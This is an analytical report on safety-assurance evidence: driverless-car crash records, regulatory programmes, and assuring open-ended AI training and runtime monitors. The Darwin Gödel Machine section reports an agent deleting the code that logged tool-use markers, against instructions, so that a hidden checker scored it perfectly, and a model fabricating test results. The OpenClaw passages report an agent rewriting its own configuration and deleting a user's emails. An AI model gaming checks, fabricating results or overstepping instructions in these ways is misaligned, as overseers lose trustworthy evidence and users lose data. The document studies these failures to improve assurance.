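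Under one proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the decision-maker framed the decision that way. For each subject, the decision-maker gives evidence that they can reason about it, explain it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an executive might have to explain the argument without AI assistance or find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated answer.

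Nobody has to understand every detail personally. An executive could rely on a statistician's calculation but would have to explain why that trust was justified and what would follow if the calculation were wrong. The statement also records what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A decision-maker could safely ignore how a testing tool works if only its result mattered, but one who didn't understand an assumption the decision depended on would have to learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

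Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trying to show sufficient understanding led them to change the system and its safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it isn't known how well the tests distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared answer.

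## Records from deployed systems and from regulators' trials

A deployed system's record can show whether claims made before its launch held up. Among driverless cars, Waymo's record is the easiest to check because the company publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

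| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

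The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. It raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

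The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The figure has changed little while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

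### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described incidents such as a parking barrier striking a car. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

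In the table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo's rate equals the human rate.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
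| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is clear, but the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists are too wide to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's longer record shows significant reductions for both, but IIHS has not repeated its analysis on the later miles. The two comparisons overlap, since IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures and the miles it analyzed are included in the longer record.

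The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference in Phoenix, but in San Francisco it still leaves Waymo's figure more than three times as high. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by the IIHS method.

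Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. However, airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo car is occupied, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

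### Deaths and new releases

Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human rate in the IIHS data, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six, so one or two crashes could still change the conclusion. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a significant result and doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths. It also has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its record includes almost no driving in snow.

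The Waymo fleet's record combines many versions of the software. Human drivers would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, so a new release no safer than they are would have about a 12% chance of driving that far without one. The record is therefore mainly evidence of what Waymo's development process has produced so far, and only a small part of it is product evidence for the latest release.

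Before deploying a release, Waymo makes a safety case whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To support this claim, engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria, and evaluate each release's hardware, driving behaviour and operations. The safety case explains why these methods and their results justify deployment. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) presents the crash results as a later part of the same cycle.

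One earlier simulation does resemble the field record. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. On the road, Waymo's cars are also much better at not hitting the vehicle ahead than at not being hit from behind. The simulated crashes were far more severe than those in the field record, so this is only a rough confirmation.

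The published comparison can't show which claims in the safety case were correct, because it measures Waymo's crashes against human rates, not the company's own forecasts. For instance, engineers might have underestimated how often sudden braking leads to a rear-end crash, but the total could still look excellent because the cars did so well at intersections. To find such an error, Waymo would have to compare each claim with that claim's safety performance indicator.

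### The Cruise crash

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that someone might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because they lacked adequate mileage figures. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, chance could easily explain that difference.

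On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and the company halted its driverless service nationwide.

Cruise hired two outside firms to investigate. The engineering firm Exponent found a product fault: the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played regulators a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging. It blamed organisational failings, namely poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

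Testers could have found the first fault by simulating a pedestrian trapped under the car after an impact. Testing the car could not have revealed the second fault, which was in Cruise's reporting to regulators. That fault matters to the safety argument because an approach such as Positive Trust Balance depends on the developer's promise to monitor its cars, and regulators have less reason to accept that promise from a company whose reports they can't rely on. The crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers, because that comparison requires crash rates.

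### Precertifying the developer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried giving more weight to the organisation. Under its proposed precertification programme, medical software companies would undergo an "excellence appraisal" of their culture and working methods. Those that did well would get a shorter review of each new product and would monitor it after launch. The pilot began in July 2017 and ended with the FDA's report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

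FDA tested, on products it had already reviewed, whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could use either a brief statement that the company was precertified, if they weren't expected to look any further, or a detailed report that they could examine themselves. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who didn't know how the appraisals worked. Reviewers could have the same difficulty with any kind of process evidence. For example, they can't easily use the statement "The company has a strong testing culture" unless they trust whoever wrote it or see the records behind it.

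The pilot also had legal problems:

- FDA limited it to nine companies, because US law restricts federal agencies from collecting the same information from ten or more without special approval.
- Formal trials had to use the procedure for new types of device, so few products were eligible.
- Any special rules set for a pilot product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies that FDA had never appraised.
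- FDA couldn't require participants to provide more information than existing law demanded, and it struggled to turn what they volunteered into a consistent method.

The FDA concluded that the programme wasn't practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. At least one expert had warned of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Derek Jones, who had objected to RAND's fleet size, complained that the final report identified 250 indicators and metrics but contained no real "key findings" (Jones 2022, *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*).

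The pilot therefore ended without showing whether well-run companies make safer medical software. Nine volunteer companies with few eligible products could hardly have shown this even without the legal obstacle.

### Approving future changes to a model

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA a narrower power, to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. For devices that use AI, FDA's guidance says a plan should have three parts:

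- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one;
- a modification protocol, covering how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update;
- an impact assessment, covering the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease and wants to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could name the kinds of camera, specify how specialists will label the new images, and require the retrained model to detect the disease in at least 90% of 300 patients who have it. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, would normally need a new application.

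FDA thus approves a procedure before the updated model exists, but the procedure includes a product test that every update must pass. This avoids the main weakness of precertification, which would have relied more on a company's general reputation. But a retrained model that actually finds only 88% of cases still has about a 16% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark in a test of 300 patients. If the company trained four such models and tested each on different patients, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark to allow for them, and a reviewer would need a log of the failed attempts.

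### The United Nations regulation

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems asks for evidence about both the manufacturer and the vehicle. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), manufacturers have to provide:

- a safety management system that covers the product's whole life and passes an audit;
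- a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk;
- results from simulation, track tests and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible;
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in service;
- a device in each vehicle that records safety data.

The audit supplies process evidence, the tests and service reports supply product evidence, and the safety case connects the two. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on the management system, safety case and service reports than on strict pass/fail tests. Earlier EU rules, available on EUR-Lex, give the complexity of automated driving as a reason to support tests with the manufacturer's own evidence that the system is safe in relevant scenarios and throughout its life.

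The value of an audit depends heavily on how deeply the auditors look. Under proposed guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors would verify that the manufacturer's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, its organisational structure, its commitment to safety and its ways of involving staff. A company's policy could cover all of this even if its managers withheld bad news from regulators. Interviews and past incident reports would better show how the company behaves under pressure. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments to the rules on management systems and service reports, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

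The regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in the Waymo comparisons, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, provided they explain their choice, and does not favor any one method.

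Waymo's injury crash rate would probably also be lower than that of careful human drivers, though nobody has the mileage data to calculate that benchmark properly. If careless driving accounted for 10% of human miles and half of all injury crashes, careful drivers would have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, instead of the 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower than that. In simulation, the company already compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

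### Status in late 2026

In June 2026, countries adopted the same requirements in two votes under separate treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put the 1998 treaty's version of the requirements into effect through its own rules.

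The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties (at least 13) object.

The US road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on subjects including safety management systems and safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

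### Whether compliance predicts failures

There is little direct evidence on whether compliance with a development standard predicts failures in service. Guerra and Hinde noted this gap for IEC 61508. Waymo's record can't fill this gap because it covers one company, with no similar fleets developed to a lower standard for comparison.

A useful study would need to assess each product's compliance before launch, then record its failures and time in use. This is difficult because serious failures are rare. Suppose the compliant products had 10 serious failures and the others had 20 over the same operating time. The compliant products' failure rate would be half that of the others, but the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.2 to 1.1, so chance could explain the difference. If most of the 20 failures came from one bad product, the evidence would be even weaker. Companies that comply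 may also have more money and more experienced engineers, which could reduce failures regardless of what the standard required.

IIHS considers the current US data system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, and Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location. The UN regulation could eventually supply service records from many manufacturers, but every approved manufacturer will have passed the audit. To learn whether better audit results predict fewer crashes, regulators would have to record how well each company did, not just that it passed.

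## When the training process is open-ended

An auditor can check a pedestrian detector's training against a list of the training images, but open-ended training has no complete list of tasks until it ends.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from an observer's point of view. The observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as successive versions of an agent, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t, and let E be the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

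- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artefact T′ > T that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes later artefacts easier to predict, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned what static looks like. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the observer cannot use the earlier channels to predict the next one.

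The novelty condition means that some later versions of the system will always be harder to predict from a single examination. But an assessor who keeps watching the system should get better at forecasting, because of the learnability condition.

### Programs that generate tasks

AdA is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The training program selects from 25 billion possible tasks, with different layouts and games, and favours those the agent will learn most from at its current level. Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design. In a related system, POET, each agent practises on its own obstacle course. POET makes small random changes to the courses, looks for challenging ones, and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Its agents eventually solved courses that were too hard to learn by direct training.

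Neither system can produce novelty forever. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and they expect POET's novelty to run out once its agents can solve every terrain its settings can describe. An assessor can therefore know the range of possible tasks before training starts, but not which tasks the agent will practise or in what order. That range can be very wide, and trying each of AdA's tasks once would take more than nine months at 1,000 tasks a second.

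### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that generates changes to an agent instead of new tasks. The agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, and it can also edit its own code. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
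2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. One improvement let the agent replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Another made it try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

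The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, so this isn't training in the usual sense. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite those rules or retrain the model. The system still raises the same problem for a safety argument as open-ended training, because nobody decided in advance which changes the agents would make.

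In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the language model wrote out made-up test results without running any tests. The agent's program added a marker to its log whenever it really used a tool. A hidden checker looked for these markers in the model's own text. A marker there would show that the model was only imitating a tool. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker had nothing to find. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the fault.

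Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". The equivalent in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers didn't want. Here the hacking also corrupted the evidence, because the log of tool use was part of the code that the agent could edit. The agent had no control over the archive, whose record of code changes shows which lines the agent removed.

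### Which process claims survive

The table lists process claims that a developer might make for an ordinary learned component and possible replacements for open-ended training.

| Usual claim | In open-ended training | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data cover the intended conditions | Fails before training, because the tasks don't exist yet | The generator can produce every required kind of task and nothing outside set limits, and the log shows how often the agent practised each kind |
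| The team followed its training plan | Survives, but the plan fixes only the rules | The generator, limits and reward stayed as approved, and the agent couldn't change them |
| The stopping point was justified | Survives if some measure of progress stays fixed | Training stopped when results on fixed reference tasks levelled off |
| Similar past systems were safe | Mostly fails, because two runs may have little in common | Repeated runs of the same process, for the same length of time, produced acceptable agents |
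| The final tests were independent | Survives and becomes more important | The test tasks and results stayed outside the training loop |

Suppose a team trains a simulated robot to walk while a generator builds the terrain. A reviewer can read the generator's code and confirm that it can produce ice, ditches and slopes of up to 30 degrees. But if the generator more often produces terrain that is difficult for the robot, the robot might train on 10,000 ditches and only 12 patches of ice. The team has to check the log after training before claiming that the robot trained enough on ice.

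The stopping point is harder to justify than for a pedestrian detector, because the tasks change along with the agent. If the generator makes the terrain harder whenever the robot improves, the robot might succeed on half of its current tasks throughout training, whether or not it is still learning. Testing it on a fixed set of reference terrains would show whether it is. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, and they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. A limited budget is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show that the agent's behaviour has settled.

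Even in ordinary training, behaviour can differ with each random seed. In open-ended training the tasks vary too, so evidence from past systems is weaker. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, suggest measuring this variation by running an open-ended process for a fixed time, copying it several times, and continuing each copy with a different seed. If ten copies of the walking robot all learned a similar gait, an assessor would have some basis for prior confidence in the next one. If two of the ten learned to throw themselves across ditches, the assessor would know that the process isn't reliable. However, ten good results after 20 days of training would be little evidence of what happens after 60.

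The logs also need to be much more detailed than for ordinary training. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025) that small early differences can grow until two runs have little in common, which makes it difficult to reproduce an agent or explain how it acquired a particular behaviour. To retrace the robot's training, the team would need the random seeds, every terrain and many intermediate versions of the robot.

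The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why independent tests matter more. Its agents read their own test logs to improve, so those tests were part of development. On Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set wasn't noticeably easier. Choosing the best of many agents probably explains much of the difference.

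### A training plan in place of a dataset

Reinforcement learning with a fixed task is an intermediate case because the agent creates its own experience by acting, but the developers decide what it has to do. AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues' version of AMLAS, covers this case and uses plans instead of datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they build the system.

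The four AMLAS data properties still apply, but mainly to the simulator. It has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent the kind of sensor readings it will get in service (relevance). The training plan has to encourage the agent to explore and to revisit situations where necessary (balance).

Imrie and colleagues' example is a simulated delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 timesteps. It must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The training plan places all the objects uniformly at random and calls for 500 attempts initially. Each attempt ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has driven for 500 timesteps. The plan also requires the team to record rewards, successes, collisions and time in unsafe zones.

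The developers ran 1,000 internal trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further trials, and used a program called a model checker to calculate how likely the model was to satisfy a formal property.

| Requirement | Internal trials | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
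| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues treat the internal results as a pass. They conclude the vehicle can't meet the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider the plans.

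The trials can't support either conclusion about the first requirement. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 57% to 63% in the internal trials and from 51% to 64% in the trials near the obstacle, so both include 60%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score at least 60.2% in 1,000 trials about 8% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was above 60%, the developers would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000 trials instead of 602. If the measured rate stayed at 60.2%, they would need about 160,000 trials. That may be feasible in a simulator, but improving the vehicle would probably be a better use of the time.

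The second requirement limits each mission, and an average can't show that every mission met it. If 80% of missions spent 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16, yet one mission in five would have spent three times the limit of 20. The trials near the obstacle do reveal a violation, because an average of 23.48 means that at least one mission exceeded 20. The model checker also calculated an average, so it has the same weakness as the internal trials. The team needed the share of missions above 20 timesteps, which it could have counted from its records.

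### Errors in the published formulas

The published formulas for model checking appear to swap the goal and the obstacle. As printed, the first formula requires the probability of a collision (mission state m = 2) to be at least 0.6, and the second requires the probability of reaching the goal (m = 3) to be at most 0.1. The reported results of 60.4% for the goal and 5.8% for collisions suggest that the team checked the properties it intended.

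The published reward formula has a similar problem. The vehicle earns a reward r for getting closer to the goal, and its total reward is r − c, where c is meant to be a penalty. But the paper gives c as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests that the code has the right sign. The reported collision rate of 7.56% is also inconsistent with 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions.

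These may only be mistakes in the paper, but an assessor would need the code and the raw results to be sure. They matter because the reward defines much of the desired behaviour, as labelled examples do for a pedestrian detector. Even a correctly written reward can produce the wrong behaviour. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which might be dangerous for some goods. They therefore want verification to use measures other than the reward and to include scenarios that could expose reward hacking.

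The delivery vehicle's training is much simpler than open-ended training. The task, simulator and reward stay the same, and a single sentence describes how the simulator places the objects. If a generator moved the obstacle to wherever the vehicle was performing worst, the plan would have to describe the generator instead, and the layouts would depend on what the vehicle had already learned. AMLAS-RL already has a small loop of this kind. The developers design the reward in stage 4, but the reward affects which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore the data properties they considered in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work.

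### Freezing a snapshot

One response to open-ended training is to ignore most of its history and test only a frozen snapshot. The argument for this is that tests and statistical calculations need a system that stays the same, and a frozen snapshot does, however strange its training was. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, take a compatible view of systems that learn in service. They warn that such learning can invalidate an accepted safety case and suggest updating the written argument at well-defined points between missions.

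The snapshot has to include everything that determines behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best score rose from 20% to 50% while the weights stayed the same, so freezing only the weights would not have frozen the parts that produced the improvement. Sheth and colleagues describe a report about OpenClaw, a software agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its users reportedly noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later, although tests of the original agent would have been out of date after the first night.

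The main objection is that a certificate for one snapshot doesn't cover the next. Sheth and colleagues express this with an estimated risk R, the harm an observer expects from an artefact given what the observer knows so far. One version may have R ≤ ε, where ε is the acceptable level, while a later one has R > ε. This defines the failure but doesn't show how often it happens. It still means each new snapshot needs its own assessment.

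Frequent changes could make this testing impractical. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or about one every four hours. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while it works on a task. Such a system leaves no time to run the tests between a change and its use. The developers would have to turn off self-modification during deployment or find another way to control it.

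Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that certification based solely on a pre-deployment snapshot is a poor fit for systems whose models and surroundings change. The objection is strong, but their proposals still use test results from before deployment, which have to come from a particular version.

### Bounding the process

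Another approach is to approve limits on the process before it starts. If the terrain generator can't build a slope steeper than 30 degrees, no run will contain one, even if nobody reviews that run. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can affect), set a time limit on each run, and let the agents change only their own Python code. These limits protected other systems regardless of which agent emerged.

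*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes something similar for the most capable AI models. Before training, a developer would need permission, a timetable, security measures and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would progress. During training, estimates at checkpoints would show how predictable that progress was. After training, the developer would still have to run agreed experiments before release. Like a predetermined change control plan for a medical device, this combines approval of the procedure with tests of the result.

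Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe and limiting how much each artefact may differ from the one before. For example, a rule might allow the robot's maximum slope to rise by only one degree before a person reviewed its gait. This would make the changes easier to follow, but a series of small, acceptable changes could still add up to a dangerous one. The reviewer would have to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version.

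However, limits on the process don't determine what an agent learns within them. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives without choosing the products. The agent that removed the markers stayed in its sandbox and edited only its own code, as the experimenters intended, but it still defeated the test. The sandbox was therefore useful evidence about the experiment's safety, but weak evidence about how the agent would behave if someone later gave it access to real systems.

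Evidence from living systems is mixed too. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but that releasing cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage without controlling their target pest. The breeders selected directly for tameness, whereas releasing the toads changed one part of a complex system and had unforeseen effects. Neither example shows how well developers could control artificial open-ended training.

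Tighter limits can also remove the reason for using an open-ended process. If developers specify every terrain and every acceptable gait, the robot is unlikely to find a solution they hadn't thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for this trade-off, in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Hughes and colleagues add that people have to understand enough of what a system produces to guide it, and they want developers to design for safety and open-endedness together. Both papers set out research problems, and Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer few confident recommendations.

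### Certifying in stages

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose approving particular combinations of use and context, then revising the list as evidence grows. They divide testing into three stages:

- Early-phase testing in a laboratory checks the basic functions and helps engineers build a model of the system.
- Transitional testing takes place under close control in realistic or real conditions, and deliberately puts the system in difficult situations to find its limits.
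- Confirmatory testing monitors ordinary use within the approved combinations.

A system can move back to an earlier stage if testing reveals a problem. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this staged process to how regulators approve medicines, first for limited uses and later for broader ones.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land immediately if it loses its wireless connection, even if a delivery robot is underneath. Suppose it loses the connection once in 1,000 flights in a suburb and once in 50 in a city, where buildings weaken the signal. If a robot is underneath in one out of 100 of these emergency landings, the drone will land on a robot about once in 100,000 suburban flights and once in 5,000 city flights. A regulator could approve suburban flights first. For the city, the designer could make the drone land on rooftops to avoid the ground robots.

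Staged approval is attractive for open-ended systems because early mistakes happen where they do less harm, and each stage supplies evidence that nobody could have had beforehand. A regulator can also approve one use without claiming to understand every possible use. But the comparison with medicines is imperfect, because a drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trials, while a drone that keeps learning may be a different product by the time it reaches the city. Its suburban record would then support the new version only if there was good reason to believe that the update hadn't made it worse. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem after retraining.

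Freezing the drone during each stage would make its record easier to interpret. If it then learned something new, the developers could decide which earlier tests to repeat. Bakirtzis and colleagues' model helps by making assumptions explicit, such as that the drone's low-level controller can fly safely between two points. If the controller had changed, the calculation about lost connections would no longer be enough, however well the drone had performed in the suburb.

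### Checking actions at runtime

The remaining option is to let the learned system change but restrict what it can do. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable learned controller with a monitor and a simpler controller that engineers have verified. If the monitor detects that a safety condition may fail, the simpler controller takes over. A related method, shielding, blocks or alters individual actions without replacing the learned controller. For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield that would replace a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

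This approach depends least on the training history. If a verified controller can always stop the walking robot safely, and the monitor activates it in time, engineers don't need to know which terrains the robot learned to walk on. They still have to show that both conditions hold, but the controller and monitor don't learn, and engineers can study them separately.

Asaadi and colleagues developed a more gradual measure for an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. A separate statistical model uses the camera images, the network's estimates and a check for unusual images to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the line, now or a short time ahead. A low probability could trigger a precaution before the aircraft leaves the runway. They tested the model in a flight simulator. The model depends partly on the same camera images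 as the network, so a misleading image could affect both.

Monitors can only react to what they can observe in time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some safety properties depend on hidden physical conditions or future events, or take too long to calculate. A monitor that relies on a learned perception system also inherits that system's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian.

The rule also has to be outside the learned system's control. In another reported OpenClaw incident, a user told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its memory, and it started deleting the user's emails. A separate program that blocked deletions until the user confirmed them would not have depended on the agent's memory. If an agent trains with such a program in place and receives less reward whenever the program intervenes, training could also favour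 actions that the program fails to detect. The developers would then need to test the program again on the trained agent, even though the program hadn't changed.

Some systems have no simple safe action to fall back on. A drone can hover and a car can usually stop, but stopping a software agent halfway through moving a company's records could damage them. Zheng and colleagues want a continuous assurance case that links each claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence remains valid. If a new component met the same requirements at its boundary with the rest of the system, engineers might need to recheck only that component. This would work best for a narrow part, such as a landing controller. Zheng and colleagues concede that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to specify safe behaviour.
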